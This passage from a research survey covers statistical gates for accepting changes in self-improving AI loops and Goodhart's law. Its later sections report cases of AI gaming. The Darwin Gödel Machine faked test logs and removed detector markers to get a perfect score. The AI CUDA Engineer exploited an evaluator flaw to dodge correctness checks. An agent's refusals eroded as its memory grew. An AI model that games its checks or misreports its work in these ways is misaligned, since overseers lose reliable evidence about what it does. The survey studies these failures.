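The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and runs both versions on the same tasks. Before each task, it bets half its money on the candidate. If only the candidate solves the task, the money grows by half, and if only the incumbent solves it, the money shrinks by half. Ties leave it unchanged. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, so the average amount of money never exceeds one unit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would be higher than one,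 a result called Ville's inequality. The gate can therefore check its money after every task and accept the candidate once the money reaches $1/\alpha$, with at most an $\alpha$ chance of accepting a candidate that is no better.

If $X_i$ is the difference in score on task $i$, between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the money staked, the money after $n$ tasks is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

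and this amount is the e-value. At an error rate of 5% the gate needs 20 units, and eight straight wins are enough ($1.5^8 \approx 25.6$). SGM's tenth test needs 2,200 units, or 19 straight wins.

The size of the bets affects which improvements the gate can detect. A gate that stakes half its money each time tends to lose money unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. If the candidate wins 60% of these tasks, a gate that stakes a fifth of its money typically reaches 20 units after about 150 of them, while one that stakes half usually loses nearly everything. Nobody knows the true gain in advance, so SGM can divide its money among several bet sizes.

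PACE, the gate that accepted almost nothing when no improvement was available, stakes half and uses a 5% error rate for every candidate. ZayxShawn also tested it when an improvement was available, by giving small models a harmful instruction that the proposer could delete. Greedy gates accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these did not help. PACE accepted only the deletion. A milder instruction lowered the model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points. PACE recovered 14 of these points and the greedy gate recovered all 18, though a sixth of the greedy gate's changes did harm.

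### Results with and without the gate

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a problem small enough for them to know the true effect of every change. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by cutting each into between 8 and 64 intervals, and a loop adjusted the number of intervals. The true score was the share of areas that the program estimated to within 0.001. In each of 40 rounds, the loop proposed a nearby setting and screened it on eight randomly drawn curves. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs:

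| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM prevented the false acceptances, all of which had done harm. But it raised the final score by only 2 points while using nine times as many tasks, and a separate 5% test for each candidate did just as well. When the required precision was ten times higher, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as SGM with less than a third as many tasks.

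The shared budget made more difference in a simulation with noisier comparisons. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs had a false acceptance with separate 5% tests, compared with at most 0.2% with SGM. However, nearly all the false acceptances SGM prevented were of changes with no effect, which do little damage. SGM also missed many real improvements. When even the best available changes won only 55% of comparisons, it accepted an average of 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests. That seems a poor trade unless useless changes do harm that the score doesn't measure.

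SGM has also been used in a short run of real training. A loop trained an image classifier, then trained three copies further with different learning rates and chose the most accurate. On 25,000 new test images, only the chosen copy was right on 3,941 and only the original classifier was right on 954, so SGM accepted the copy. The next round's candidate had gained 0.4 percentage points on the development images. In the test, however, only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the previously accepted copy was right on 405, so SGM rejected the candidate. A final check on 12,804 unused images supported both decisions. The accepted change had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 points. A separate 5% test would have led to the same two decisions.

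### How many tasks a test needs

Wu and colleagues give a number of tasks that is always enough for one simple test, which accepts a candidate if its average lead exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/n}$. If the true gain is $\mu$ and the test should detect it with probability $1-\beta$, it is enough to have

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

With a total error budget of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, this comes to:

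| True gain | First test | Hundredth test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 51,000 paired tasks | about 113,000 |
| 10 points | about 2,000 | about 4,500 |

A test needs many tasks mainly because the gain it must detect is small. Dividing the total allowed error probability among many tests adds relatively little, because each test's error rate affects the number of tasks only through its logarithm. To detect a 2-point gain, the millionth test would need about 231,000 tasks, four and a half times as many as the first.

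A better test needs fewer tasks. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the two versions differ on every task, but successive versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Suppose only the candidate solves 6% of tasks, only the incumbent solves 4%, and they tie on the rest. A test that uses only the tasks on which the versions' results differ, as SGM did with the images, needs about 2,000 tasks at first, ties included, and 7,000 by the hundredth test. This is far fewer than 51,000, but even the first test needs about four times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified contains.

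Many real test sets are smaller still. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes self-improvement loops for contract review and similar work. Their ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases. If a candidate and the current system differed on ten of 100 cases, the candidate would have to win at least nine of those ten to pass SGM's first test. From the seventh test onward, even winning all ten would not be enough.

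If the number of tasks per test never grows, the loop may eventually stop changing. Wu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a loop with a fixed error budget and a limit on the evidence in each test will accept only finitely many changes. Their bound is far too large to predict when the last change would come. The result need not hold for a loop that keeps enlarging its tests.

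### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

Limiting the chance of making even one mistake is too strict for many self-improvement loops. One useless change among twenty good ones does little damage to a coding agent, and the designer can probably undo it later. For such cases, statisticians have a looser standard that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are wrong.

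*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies this standard to self-improvement. Its gate, TRUST, also uses e-values, but each accepted change makes later tests easier to pass, because another mistake would then be a smaller share of all accepted changes. The experiments used an error budget of 30% over 30 rounds, so each round gets 1% by default. In the first round, that 1% allows a test with an error rate of 1%, which requires an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, the same 1% allows an error rate of 5%, which requires an e-value of only 20. A language model can assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if the model assigns it badly.

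Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy gate, PACE and two versions of SGM. Two language models worked on three benchmarks, with five runs for each combination. These are averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | Final gain, points | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM, simple test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
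| SGM, variance-based test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The two SGM gates accepted three changes in total. This is about what the sample-size formula predicts, since the loops had only 200 validation examples. At that sample size, a change needs a gain of about 32 points to have an 80% chance of passing the simple test the first time it is used.

TRUST cut the share of bad acceptances from 45.59% to 2.78%. PACE's share was lower still, but TRUST accepted more of the helpful candidates. TRUST led the greedy gate by only 1.2 points in final gain, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted many bad changes but also half of the good ones, and on these tasks the two effects nearly balanced. TRUST was much steadier, with the largest fall from an earlier high point during a run averaging 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the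 greedy gate.

The 2.78% is a measurement, and Gao and colleagues prove a much weaker bound. With their settings, the theorem guarantees that on average at most 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more, so a change that lowers it by 9 points doesn't count as an error.

Small permitted losses can add up. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon called this problem bio-creep in a 2021 study of how regulators might approve updates to machine learning software used as a medical device. If a regulator approves any update that is at most 1 point worse than the current version, ten approvals could leave the software 10 points worse, even though each update met the standard. TRUST also compares each candidate with the current version, so its guarantee does not rule out this kind of decline. The measured declines were tiny, but over hundreds of rounds it would be safer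 to compare candidates with the original version as well.

### Why reusing a benchmark spoils the test

All these calculations assume that the tasks had no influence on the candidate. Most loops break this assumption, since they test every candidate on the same benchmark and let the results guide the next proposal.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a loop submits 101 sets of random answers. About half will score above 50% by luck. The loop reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote over all the sets. The vote will get about 64% of the 500 questions right, even without access to the answer key, because the 101 scores contain information about the answers. On new questions, it would be no better than guessing. A significance test that ignored the earlier submissions would put the 64% result more than six standard errors above chance.

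Self-improving agents don't submit random answers, but their proposers often read the results on individual tasks, which reveal much more than a total score. PACE reuses 40 questions in every round, and ZayxShawn presents its 5% limit on false acceptances as a guarantee for each candidate, not for the whole run. With 100 useless candidates, that limit allows five false acceptances on average. *SAGE* (2026) acknowledges that a gate that counts wins and losses on a reused validation set also lacks a guarantee for the whole run.

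The obvious remedy is to use fresh tasks for every test, but these are expensive. Two methods from 2015 keep a fixed set of tasks usable for longer by revealing less about it, which gives the improvement loop less to overfit to. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout. If a candidate's score on the holdout is close to its score on the development data, the system reports only the development score. Otherwise it reports the holdout score with some noise added. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, intended for competition leaderboards, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

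SGM's image experiment instead froze each candidate, then drew images at random from one fixed pool for both tests. Each test is valid for accuracy on that pool, even though the same image can come up again. But if a loop gradually adapts to the pool, its accuracy there becomes a worse guide to its accuracy on other images, and the test can't detect the difference. TRUST requires stronger evidence from tasks that the loop has used before. In one setting, the strongest version of this correction reduced the share of unhelpful acceptances from 23% to zero. TRUST's guarantee depends on the correction having the right strength, but Gao and colleagues have no method for finding it.

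### Why Wang, Dorchen and Jin cap capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that a loop can safely reuse one validation set any number of times if the designer limits in advance the capacity of what the loop can build. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. The family of rules that label every number above some cutoff as positive has a VC dimension of 1, because it can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative.

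If the family has a VC dimension of at most $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error measured on $n$ validation examples is close to the true error for every predictor in the family at once. The largest gap is roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The estimate then holds regardless of how the loop used earlier results to choose a candidate, because it applies to every candidate the loop could have chosen.

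The Two-Gate rule therefore accepts a candidate only if it belongs to the family that the designer fixed before seeing the validation data and reduces the measured error by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. The $2\varepsilon$ is there because the incumbent's measured error may be too high by up to $\varepsilon$ and the candidate's too low by up to $\varepsilon$. The true error then falls by at least $\tau$ with each accepted change. If it starts at 40% and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the loop can accept at most 20 changes.

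A self-improving loop can lose the ability to learn if nothing limits how complex its predictors can become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call a problem learnable if enough data guarantees a nearly optimal predictor, whatever the source of the data. They prove that self-modification preserves this property if and only if the set of all predictors the loop could ever build has a finite VC dimension. In their example, a loop classifies data with polynomials and adds a higher power whenever this improves the fit. Polynomials up to any fixed degree are learnable, but if the degree can grow without limit, the loop can eventually fit any set of examples perfectly, including any errors in them. A perfect fit then no longer shows that the predictor will work on new data.

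A coding agent probably could not satisfy such a cap. If a loop may add up to 1,000 characters of code to its harness, at 8 bits per character, there are about $2^{8000}$ possible additions. Under a similar guarantee for finite families, measuring all of them to within 5 points would take about 1.1 million tasks. This estimate is very pessimistic, because nearly all of those additions are gibberish that no agent would write. The theorem is more useful as a warning that a fixed benchmark becomes less reliable as a loop gains more freedom to change itself.

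The guarantee also requires the gate itself to stay fixed. A second gate could control changes to the first, but the second would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not claim to solve this regress.

### The cost of evaluation

Sengupta built an SGM-style gate into a coding agent. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while all the other parts of the system together took about 7, and Sengupta left the gate out of the main experiments. In a separate run with the gate as the only active component, it accepted no changes, so the agent was effectively the same as in the control run. But the agent solved 36 of 52 tasks, compared with 29 in the control. This difference of seven tasks, apparently due to chance, is larger than the improvement of five that Sengupta reports for the full system.

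Testing adds little time when a system is much faster to run than to build. In SGM's image experiment, training took about four hours and the two tests took about a minute, less than half a percent of the total. An image classifier needs a fraction of a second for each image, while a coding agent may work for many minutes on each task.

One way to use fewer evaluations is to predict which changes are worth testing. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, trained a simple model to score edits before running them. Each run on Polyglot used 9,280 evaluations, including 6,144 to measure the 96 sample edits used to train the model. With GPT-4o, the resulting agents solved 28.4% of held-out tasks, compared with 25.7% for agents that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method found with the same number of evaluations. Over twelve runs, that difference is borderline statistically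 significant. An entire run used less than a tenth of the roughly 102,000 evaluations that SGM's simple test would need to confirm one 2-point gain.

These costs may determine how much a loop can improve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the costs of verification and evaluation determine the highest performance that reliable changes to a harness can reach.

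### How the guarantees compare with proof

A statistical gate avoids the Gödel machine's main practical problem because nobody has to describe the world in axioms. But its guarantee is much narrower. SGM tests whether a candidate has a higher average score than the current version now, while the Gödel machine's target theorem covers the rest of the machine's lifetime. SGM could therefore accept a rewrite that raises the score but deletes the part of the system that proposes improvements.

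Proofs alone do not close this gap. Wang, Dorchen and Jin analyze agents that change themselves only after formally proving that the change raises their immediate utility, and these agents can still end up unable to learn. A proof of a short-term gain on limited data does not protect against overfitting. The Gödel machine's advantage comes from proving a much stronger statement.

Neither method corrects a bad measure. In one of Wahi's loops, an optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced no usable ratings, so the software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. These scores happened to be closer to the human ratings on average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A larger sample could only have made the gate more confident in the broken judge. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*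 (2026) proposes a gate that subtracts both the sampling error and an upper bound on the evaluator's bias from a candidate's measured lead. If a candidate leads by 6 points, with 2 points of sampling error and up to 3 of bias, the gate counts only 1 point as established. The designer still has to obtain that bound by comparing the evaluator with something more trustworthy.

The difference matters most for rare disasters. SGM's error budget can cover a billion tests, but this does not meet Yudkowsky's demand for a system that can safely change itself a billion times, because SGM tests only the average score. With a total error budget of 1%, the billionth test would need only about 324,000 tasks to detect a 2-point gain, while ruling out a ruinous failure by testing would take about 300 billion trials per change. An agent that solves 2% more tasks but destroys its user's files once in a million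 tasks has a higher average score and would probably pass. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

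## What goes wrong when a loop optimizes its own measure of success

A statistical gate can show that a score has really risen, but not that the score still tracks what the designer wants. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", and a self-improvement loop applies this pressure in every round.

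### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can weaken the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus an unrelated difference, so selecting for high proxy scores also selects for that difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did worse on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the 50 tasks used in its search, probably because of the winner's curse. A designer can predict this kind of gap and discount the winner's score.

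Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates outside the range in which the proxy and the goal agreed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that a loop had evolved to match real decisions on scientific papers. The reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Its standards probably failed on a kind of paper they weren't developed for, although the AI-written papers may have been better.

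Causal Goodhart occurs when a change improves the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. In Wahi's loop, for example, the optimizer lowered the judge's measured error by breaking the judge instead of improving its judgment.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose aims differ from the designer's exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the money. In a self-improvement loop, the system itself can be the agent that exploits the measure.

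### A perfect score with the fault still there

The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes falsely reported using its tools. According to Sakana AI, it wrote a fake log of tests running and passing, although no test had run. The log became part of the model's context, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues used the loop to try to fix this. The agent's code added markers to its records of real tool calls. If a detector found those markers in the model's own text, that showed the model was imitating a call. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. The agents could not see the detector's code and were instructed to leave the markers alone.

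Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with real countermeasures, such as deleting imitated tool results from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, although the model could still invent tool results. A gate that kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept this one instead of the one that had made real progress.

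The agent may not have been trying to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which is a routine kind of tidying. The loop would have rewarded the change whatever the intent. The researchers caught it because the archive records every edit, but reading the edits would be much harder after two thousand modifications than after two.

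Sakana AI had a more public failure in February 2025 with the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster GPU kernels. The company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel, listed as about 150 times faster than the original, was about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel could apparently pass by returning memory that still held the right answer from the original program.

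### Why more search can make the result worse

Neither failure was due to random error, so a larger benchmark would not have prevented it. To see what more search does when a score is measured perfectly, suppose that 99% of a proposer's changes are ordinary. Their effect on the score equals their true effect, which averages zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The other 1% exploit a flaw in the evaluator, which raises the score by 15 points while making the system 5 points worse. A loop that keeps the top scorer then gets these average results:

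| Candidates tried | Change in score | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.6 | +3.7 |
| 100 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | +15.0 | −5.0 |

An exploit is rare among ten candidates, so the loop usually picks a good ordinary change, but a thousand candidates will almost certainly include an exploit, which the loop will pick. Testing more candidates equally carefully always improved the winner on average in the earlier example with random noise, but here it eventually makes the winner worse. This happens after fewer candidates if the proposer is better at finding exploits.

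*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a similar failure in a simulated recommendation system. The researchers scored 100,000 candidate algorithms by how well each would satisfy a user over 100 recommendations. The calculation was exact, but it underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's stated preferences. Although the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, the top-scoring algorithm achieved a real satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available.

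### Overoptimizing a reward model

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from reward models, neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them as evaluators when training chatbots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on that model's choices, then optimized answers against the proxies.

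They used two methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

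Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, the proxy's score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers and then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moved the answers away from those the proxy had learned from.

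Those experiments used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain $\Delta$ obeys

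$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so extra optimization is useless once the data run out.

Aouad and his co-authors tested this with Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. With noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with little more than half for a straight line in $M$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

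If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. Under the theory, $K$ should also grow in step with $\log M$. Since the divergence of best-of-$n$ grows as $\log n$, the number of candidates a learned evaluator can usefully choose among should grow roughly in proportion to its data. The proxies were small by 2026 standards, and a model rather than people supplied the labels, but the experiments and the theory suggest that a loop with a learned evaluator can't keep improving just by searching harder.

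### When a few huge errors decide the winner

Heavy optimization does not always make candidates worse eventually. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example with random noise, candidates with higher scores are still better on average.

The outcome is different if huge errors are more common than huge improvements. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, while errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of an error exceeding $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for any $x$ above 1. Then one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 10, but only about one in $10^{23}$ has a true value above 10. A very high score is therefore almost certainly due to an error, and the candidate's true value is probably close to average.

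El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove versions of this result for several distributions. If the true value has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law like the one above, stricter selection first raises the true value and then lowers it again, until selecting is no better than choosing at random. With exponentially distributed errors, the true value levels off instead. For power-law errors they suggest never keeping a smaller top share of candidates than about

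$$\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the goal. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14%. Keeping the best of 100 candidates would require a correlation of about 0.99995. This rule is probably too strict for many loops, because the decline starts much later if true improvements can also be very large. When huge improvements are more common than huge errors, strict selection works very well.

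Limiting how far a model can move from its original behaviour does not solve the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero. Suppose the original model produces an answer whose reward is too high by a million once in $10^{18}$ attempts. If training raises this to once in 100,000, the average reward goes up by 10, even though the other 99,999 answers are no better than before. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers.

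Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 texts written by a language model scores that were roughly normally distributed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modestly higher scores. These results are encouraging, but both models were small, and the tests examined the distribution of rewards, not of errors.

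The guarantee for light-tailed errors also assumes that the errors are independent of true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If true value and error are normally distributed and true value varies more, stricter selection still raises true value without limit, at a rate that depends on the correlation between the two. In another example, large errors occur mostly in poor candidates. Stricter selection then drives true value toward its minimum, and does so faster when huge errors are rarer.

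This second case seems closer to reward hacking, where the same change raises the score and does damage. Strictly speaking, benchmark scores can't have heavy tails, because they are capped at 100%. But in the example with 1,000 candidates, an exploit worth 15 points was enough to make the system worse.

### Changes that nobody scored

A loop can also change a property that its evaluator doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out safety, a loop could amplify misalignment over many generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, but they didn't test whether properties like safety had drifted.

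Shuai Shao and colleagues measured this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). One coding agent, built on a large Qwen3 model, learned from a memory of its own past work. It refused about 99% of requests for malicious code before it built up this memory and about 54% afterward. A likely explanation is that the memory held only examples in which doing as asked had succeeded.

Even a weak side effect can add up over many rounds. Suppose an edit's effect on the score has a correlation of −0.1 with its effect on the strength of refusals. If the loop picks the highest-scoring of ten edits each round, refusals weaken by about 0.15 standard deviations of a single edit's effect. After a hundred rounds, the total is about 15 standard deviations. A property unrelated to the score can decay too, because most random changes to something that works well make it worse, and selecting on the score doesn't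 filter them out.

The drift is not always harmful. AIDE²'s research agents became less prone to reward hacking, although the loop never selected for that. Designers have to think to measure a property before they can tell which way it has moved.

### Hidden, protected and multiple measures

Hiding the scoring code seems to reduce hacking. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, agents hacked more often when they could read the detection functions. But the agent with the false perfect score appeared while the functions were hidden. An agent can break a measurement whose code it cannot see, and the loop will keep the result.

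Preventing the system from editing its evaluator is also necessary but not enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent and the AI CUDA Engineer interfered with what their evaluators relied on, the markers and the contents of memory respectively, without rewriting the evaluators themselves. A designer could close these gaps by recording tool calls outside the agent's own code and testing each kernel in fresh memory, but these fixes would not address undiscovered gaps or an evaluator that accurately measures the wrong thing.

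Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies, though they leave open how to do it. Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If the errors of $k$ measures each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $r$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

If the errors of different measures have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of measures removes only half the error variance. The method of combining them matters too. Suppose each of three independent judges makes a wild error on one candidate in 1,000. A single wild error is enough to spoil the average, so this happens for about three candidates in 1,000. Spoiling the median takes two wild errors on the same candidate, which happens for about three candidates in a million.

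Judges built from similar models are unlikely to be independent. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some of their errors. Measures of different kinds, such as tests, a human review and a check of running costs, should share fewer errors, though they could still all miss the same fault.

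### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

Another remedy is to update the evaluator as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total optimization distance $d$ into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. They assumed that each new reward model would be as good for the new answers as the first was for the old ones. Updating the reward model does not reduce regressional Goodhart, whose effect is part of $\alpha$.

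The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) of Iacob and colleagues applies this idea to self-modifying agents. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The system evolves agents that do a task together with evaluators that judge their work, and divides the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents, so their scores are comparable.
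2. Meanwhile, the loop develops rival evaluators and tests them on a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it has a better score on the anchor.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because old and new scores would measure different things.

The anchor keeps the agents and evaluators from simply drifting into agreement with each other. If $Q$ is an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and each estimate of it is off by at most $\eta$, then

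$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

If estimates are accurate to within 2 points, a replacement can be up to 4 points worse than its predecessor. Scoring each evaluator on every example in the anchor removes that loss, but an evaluator that scores better on the anchor may still not judge better elsewhere.

#### Results with and without objective tests

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. Their best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar loop with fixed evaluation. The reported rates for evolved agents are all multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may contain as few as 28 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7% to 69.9%, but their search used fewer tokens.

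The system is more useful where the agents' work has no objective test. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from an RQGM writer and 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator writer, after searches that used about the same resources. One of the four reviewers came from the RQGM itself, but the lead holds without that reviewer, at 42.0% to 25.7%. The lead may still depend on preferences that AI reviewers share, since no person judged the papers. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with individual acceptance rates from 5% to 86% for papers by the RQGM's best writer.

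The proof-writing results are weaker. The best RQGM prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 on olympiad problems, against 4.07 for a human-designed prover and 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator prover. With the RQGM's own grader excluded, the RQGM prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08. The RQGM prover also earned full marks less often than the human-designed one.

To correct the reviewer's leniency toward AI-written papers, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and matched 80% of the real decisions, somewhat fewer than the lenient reviewer had. But similar acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and the anchor has no labels for the AI papers to check this against. The loop could therefore replace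 a bias in favour of AI papers with a bias against them and still record an improvement.

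## How far a language model can improve using its own judgment

Some self-improvement loops, unlike the Red Queen Gödel Machine, have no outside labels to check their evaluators against. In these loops, a language model answers questions, judges its own answers, and uses those judgments to improve. If this worked without limit, models could keep improving in fields where nobody has an answer key, or where their work has become too advanced for people to mark.

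A model can use its own judgment to revise a single answer, but the benefit doesn't carry over to the next question. Developers can also train the model on answers it has judged, which keeps the benefit in its weights for the next round. Only training makes a self-improvement loop, but revision is a simpler test of whether a model's judgment is good enough to help it.

### Revising an answer without outside help

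*Self-Refine* (2023) describes the basic method of revision, in which one language model uses three prompts to write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using the feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. In one example, the model criticizes its reply to someone interested in table tennis for containing no information about the game, then writes a more engaging one. The method worked well on tasks like this but made almost no difference to mathematical reasoning.

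Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their solutions to reasoning problems without telling them which solutions were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Stopping this way keeps the model from changing right answers, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't do it.

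Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a review corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers but spoils a share $r$ of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,r$$

When a model's accuracy is 95.5%, keeping it there requires a review that is 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so its review has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

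In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), Bentley DeVilling had three small models revise their answers ten times. Without outside help, the amount of text that changed per revision fell by 55% between the early and late rounds. A single outside check in the third round raised the amount of change by 28%. These figures don't measure whether the answers improved, and a model with a good answer should stop changing it. They are therefore stronger evidence that unaided revision runs out of new material than that it fails to improve answers.

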